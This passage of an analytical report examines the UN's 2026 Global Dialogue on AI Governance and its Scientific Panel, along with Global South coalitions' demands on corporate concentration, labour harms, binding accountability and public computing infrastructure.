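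Established organisations could take part in the Dialogue. Raman Jit Singh Chima of APC, one of the five groups behind the 2025 survey response, addressed a plenary on the second day (Chima 2026, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). But APC has long experience of UN meetings, and a local group opposing a data centre would have had a much harder time getting there.

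### Whether governments can speak for the South

A defender of the Dialogue could reply that the South was well represented because its governments attended in large numbers. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's particular strength is to bring all countries together on formally equal terms, which a G7 or OECD meeting cannot do. But so many countries find it hard to agree on more than the minimum acceptable to all of them.

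But Southern governments and Southern campaigners don't necessarily want the same things. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement that the G77 and China delivered in Geneva, whereas the Forum's submission refers to human rights throughout. Southern governments also differ among themselves. Uruguay, which had spoken for the G77 in February, invoked international human rights law in its own statement. A state's seat therefore represents its people only as far as the government shares their concerns, which is why the Forum wanted separate places for communities and movements.

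Oweke looks at the same problem from the governments' side, having represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that a scientific panel needs political legitimacy, which means governments must feel that it responds to their priorities and reflects their circumstances. It also needs scientific credibility, which depends on rigorous methods and the freedom to report findings that governments dislike. Policymakers ignore the science if governments are too little involved, but too much involvement damages it.

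The UN's climate and biodiversity panels let governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists keep control of the evidence. Their assessments take years, whereas the AI Panel has to report annually, and its members work without that kind of government supervision. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a modest way for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Northern governments firmly opposed any channel for political influence.

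Like the G77, the coalition wanted more Southern experts, but it wanted an independent committee to choose them, which is closer to the North's view of how to protect the science. A regional quota may win governments' trust, and with over 2,600 applicants, the UN probably would still have had enough candidates. But a quota doesn't guarantee that the experts chosen are free of pressure from their governments or employers.

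Oweke thinks much now depends on procedures, which the resolution left almost entirely to the Panel. Its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out how members select evidence and review drafts. He wants those decisions to be transparent and the reports to include diverse perspectives. At the February vote, the United Kingdom asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish rules for managing differences of opinion. Such rules could affect whether the few members who work in the South can get a minority view into the final report.

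## Whether the two bodies can check corporate power

Governments can check a company in at least four ways. They can publish evidence about what it does, agree on norms for its conduct, impose duties that a court or regulator enforces, or pay for a public alternative so that people depend on the company less. Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel the power to publish evidence and the Dialogue a weak form of the power to agree on norms.

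The United Nations lists transparency, accountability and human oversight among the Dialogue's themes, so delegates can discuss how companies behave. But neither body can build a public data centre, fine a company or order it to change a product.

IT for Change and its partners want governments to use all four methods, and they argued for this in three texts in 2026. In April, Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026), who both work for IT for Change, listed conditions for AI production in *AI Governance from the South*. They based the list on a February roundtable in New Delhi that members of the Global Digital Justice Forum had organised with other groups. The Forum sent the UN its policy demands on 7 May. In July it issued a joint statement with the Global South Alliance, another network of civil society groups from developing countries. CIPESA (2026), a digital policy organisation for East and Southern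 Africa, published the statement.

Different signatories make much the same argument. They say that a few companies control AI production, that people in the Global South bear most of the harm, and that companies' voluntary promises have failed to protect them. They conclude that AI needs binding rules and public money.

### How concentrated AI is

Shobhit S. and Sanjay describe a market in which each advantage leads to another. Only rich companies can afford the computing power to train leading models. The same companies hold data from years of running search engines, social networks and online shops, and they pay enough to draw researchers out of universities. More than two thirds of AI researchers now work in the private sector, up from less than half in 2001. Deals between companies concentrate the market further. Microsoft, for example, invested over $13 billion in OpenAI and was for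 a time its only cloud provider.

According to the July statement, American and Chinese companies "control over 90% of global AI data center capacity", but it cites no source. The figure probably comes from a June 2025 New York Times report by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur, which drew on data from Oxford University and other research. They reported that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. That excludes data centres that companies and governments run for themselves, so the statement applies the figure too broadly.

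A second 90% figure appeared in the week of the statement. According to the preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released on 1 July, the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China hosted 15%. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) added the two shares to get 90%. This figure is based on where the clusters are, not who owns them. An American company's cluster in Malaysia would count towards the rest of the world, so American and Chinese companies' share could well be higher than 90%.

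*Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites a finding by the think tank RAND that American chatbots received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6%. The Panel reports that institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. It also names three companies that each hold at least 80% of a market that chipmaking depends on: Nvidia for designing AI chips, TSMC for making the most advanced ones, and ASML for the machines that print them.

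The best objection is that AI is getting cheaper and easier to copy. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Many developers also release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A health ministry summarising patient records would hardly notice that gap. With an open-weight model, it could keep the records in the country, and the developer couldn't cut off its access.

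The two coalitions reply that even open models often depend on privately owned infrastructure for hosting and distribution. This is a good answer for large models, which need more chips than most ministries own, but a weaker one for small models that run on a single computer. Building the next leading model also remains expensive, even though using models has become cheaper. The Panel reports a projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle will make $770 billion in capital investments in 2026, about five times what they spent in 2023. So the claim of concentration holds for chips, cloud services and the training of the most advanced models, but it is becoming weaker for the models that most people could use.

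### Who bears the costs

AI companies pay people to label images, transcribe speech and sort through violent material. Shobhit S. and Sanjay argue that layers of subcontractors make it hard to hold the company at the top responsible for how these workers are treated. They write that after lawsuits and press reports about content moderation in Kenya, Meta moved the work to Ghana and kept similar labour practices. They also mention Syrian refugees in Lebanon who take low-paid data work because they have no work permits, and a court case in Chile over a planned Google data centre.

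These cases show that people in the South are harmed, but not that the South bears most of the harm. The Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the global AI supply chain, though it does state that the environmental effects fall disproportionately on the South. But if three quarters of the computing power in the largest clusters is in the United States, much of the electricity and water those clusters use must come from there too.

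The premise is stronger as a claim about who gets something in return. An American town with a data centre may face higher bills, but the company that owns it pays taxes and hires its engineers in the same country. The moderators in Ghana get no comparable benefit from the company's success.

### Whether voluntary commitments have failed

The Forum states flatly that voluntary safety commitments have failed, citing growing evidence of harm from AI in the International AI Safety Report of 2026. Growing harm alone doesn't prove this, because more people use AI every year and the harm might have grown faster without the commitments.

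The Panel's report offers better support. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Developers also decide when a model is too dangerous to release, and nobody outside the company verifies that decision, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its promise. Companies do sometimes hold back, though. According to the same report, developers restricted access in 2026 to models that were very good at finding software flaws.

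There is little proof that binding rules work better. The Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effects. The coalition avoids this problem by asking for a "precautionary" approach. In its strong form, this requires developers to show that a product is safe before releasing it, so a lack of evidence counts against the company. Whether that is wise depends on how much one fears losing useful products while evidence is gathered. None of the three texts discusses that risk at length.

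### The remedies

Lawmakers usually apply the word "redline" to uses of AI they want to ban, such as building weapons of mass destruction. Shobhit S. and Sanjay use it more broadly. They start from "baselines", conditions that all AI production must meet. For them, a redline is the point at which breaching a baseline makes the system unacceptable, even if the finished product is harmless.

Take the people who filter violent videos. The baseline is that they have limits on exposure, psychological care, and the right to refuse a harmful task without losing their livelihood. The redline rules out any AI system that depends on such work without enforceable safeguards. The list covers three more fields in the same way:

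- In AI markets, regulators would act before a company becomes dominant, and nobody could hold exclusive control over essential inputs in a way that shuts out newcomers.
- On ecology, developers would assess a system's whole life cycle, from mining to disposal, and local communities would have to consent to new infrastructure.
- On democracy, independent auditors would check the algorithms that shape public debate, and governments would ban mass surveillance with AI.

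One of the most practical proposals is "joint and several liability" for labour abuses, which would let an injured moderator claim full compensation from either the subcontractor or the company that ordered the work. The company could then no longer escape liability by moving a contract from Kenya to Ghana.

Other items would stop much of today's AI if governments applied them literally. Before any system went into use, there would have to be verifiable information about labour conditions along its whole value chain and an ecological assessment of its life cycle. Yet Shobhit S. and Sanjay point out that companies don't publish the figures needed to work out a particular system's energy or water use. They propose no transition period and don't say who would enforce the rules. The list is more useful as a set of aims for legislators than as a draft law.

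The Forum's submission comes closer to describing an institution. It asks for an independent mechanism that would require risk assessments of high-risk systems before they go into use and audit the systems afterwards. The two coalitions' July statement asks governments to adopt a proposed UN treaty on transnational corporations and human rights "without delay" and adapt it to AI. The UN Human Rights Council set up a working group in 2014 to draft the treaty, although the United States voted against. A treaty binds only the states that join, so American courts could ignore this one if the United States stayed out. Other countries could still apply it to what American companies do on their territory. The Dialogue could urge governments to finish the treaty, but they are negotiating it elsewhere.

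The Forum endorses the UN human rights office's call for moratoria, or temporary bans, on high-risk AI until safeguards exist, and for permanent bans on uses that can't comply with human rights law. The July statement names remote biometric recognition (identifying people at a distance, for instance by their faces), social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. The two bodies can discuss civilian uses of the first three, but weapons are outside their remit.

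The coalitions use the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to claim money for AI infrastructure in developing countries. They argue that trade, tax and intellectual property rules move wealth from South to North, so those who benefited should pay. China is hard to place because it negotiates alongside developing countries at the UN, yet the coalitions count its companies among those that dominate AI. If the states that caused more of the problem owe more, China should probably pay, but the coalitions don't specify in their statement who owes what.

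Some of the money would go to the Forum's proposed network of research centres, which it calls a "CERN for AI" after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. A central hub would coordinate the network, and researchers from the South could use the centres' computers. The Forum wants public funding because private investors avoid infrastructure with high risks and low returns. It gives no budget, and no plausible one would match the $770 billion that the big American firms are spending. But a public network wouldn't need to compete with them to build a good speech model for Amharic or Quechua.

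McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. He worries that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI will deepen this dependence if technology firms contribute computing power or expertise. A publicly owned network with its own models would avoid most of this dependence, but it would still need chips, almost certainly from Nvidia.

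### The case for a forum without powers

Others think a forum without binding powers is worth having because every state can join it. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when international cooperation is shrinking. It presents the choice of El Salvador and Estonia to chair the first meeting as a move away from the Western states that usually dominate such talks. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a roadmap so that each yearly meeting can build on the last.

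The reasoning is that governments that would refuse to negotiate a treaty may still come to talk, and that talks can produce language that later becomes law. For example, the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was the basis for two binding covenants that the General Assembly adopted in 1966. But that took 18 years, and if IT for Change is right about dependence, each year would make it harder for countries to leave the big companies. The Forum seems to accept part of the case for talks, since it goes to the meetings and tries to improve them.

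### What came out of the first year

The Panel has four members from big American technology firms, but its preliminary report was still blunt about companies. The Panel warned that dominant firms could charge excessive prices, that a supplier could put pressure on a country by withdrawing computing power, and that concentration raised concerns about "possible regulatory capture and lack of accountability". Outsiders can't know what, if anything, the industry members softened. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, went further in a separate message, which Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes: "Concentration of capability is becoming concentration of political power."

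The Panel was more careful about liability. It found that a lack of transparency makes it hard to hold developers legally accountable, and wrote that liability rules need to cope with AI agents, systems that act on their own and can cause harm when no identifiable person is in control. But it left the question of how liability law should adapt for further study. In their joint report of 31 July, published by the Global Network Initiative, the Forum and four other coalitions made the Panel's finding sound firmer than it was by writing that the Panel had found it questionable whether existing rules could hold transnational corporations to account.

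McNeil credits the Panel with addressing economic power, but criticises it for recommending no reforms that would redistribute control. The Panel recommended none largely because the resolution bars it from prescribing policy. It came close to doing so at times, for example when it wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems".

The Co-Chairs' summary of the Dialogue was much milder. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital office (UN ODET), lists the four areas where the Co-Chairs saw agreement emerging. The table compares these areas with what the coalitions asked for in May and July.

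| Demand | In the four areas of agreement? |
|---|---|
| Human rights throughout AI's life cycle | Yes, with emphasis on protecting children |
| Public money for computing in the South | Partly: sustained investment and access to technology, but no public facility |
| Common but differentiated responsibilities | No |
| Binding accountability for companies | No |
| Moratoria on high-risk systems | No |
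| The treaty on transnational corporations | No |

This is a demanding test, because the four areas cover only what the Co-Chairs thought participants were moving towards agreement on. But the fourth area begins from the idea that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", which treats companies as partners in governing AI. The coalition wants governments to govern the companies.

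The five coalitions wrote their report before the summary came out and told the Co-Chairs what the summary should contain. They wanted the precautionary approach to be the baseline for AI, and work to start on binding accountability standards for the whole value chain. They asked for international cooperation on liability, including ways to trace a harm back to a particular design choice. They also wanted a list of uses that call for a ban or moratorium, such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. They cited a 2024 General Assembly resolution to present the list as applying what states had already accepted. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants had made the same case for bans at a session in Geneva that the Forum ran with another coalition and the UN human rights office.

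The joint report's call for "non-negotiable requirements" on labour, ecological sustainability, public accountability and the distribution of value clearly comes from the April brief, where Shobhit S. and Sanjay used almost the same words. So by July, five coalitions had backed an idea that IT for Change's staff wrote up in April. The bigger alliance kept the demands about rights and accountability but dropped some of the most ambitious economic ones: common but differentiated responsibilities, the treaty on corporations and the public computing facility. The other coalitions may not have supported them, or the drafters may have stayed closer to what speakers discussed in Geneva.

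### The way to New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it. According to the United Nations, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as the meeting's Co-Chairs on 16 October 2026. The Panel also plans thematic briefs, possibly including ones on AI's effect on the environment and on whether governance instruments work. Briefs on these two subjects could supply evidence that the coalition's argument now lacks.

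The new Co-Chairs are planning consultations for the months before the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the Panel's work as a guide. The five coalitions want some consultations to be online and in the regions. They also asked the Co-Chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, which falls between the two Dialogues.

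Governments' 2027 talks on "common understandings" matter most for the coalition because they could turn a demand into an agreed norm. The talks will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Human rights assessments have a fair chance of getting into an agreed text, since governments already accept the principle behind them. A duty on rich states to pay for AI in the South will be much harder to get.

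On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Independent oversight would go beyond anything the Panel or the Dialogue can do now. But a framework for managing risks could leave ownership unchanged, a complaint IT for Change has made about AI regulation since 2023. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.
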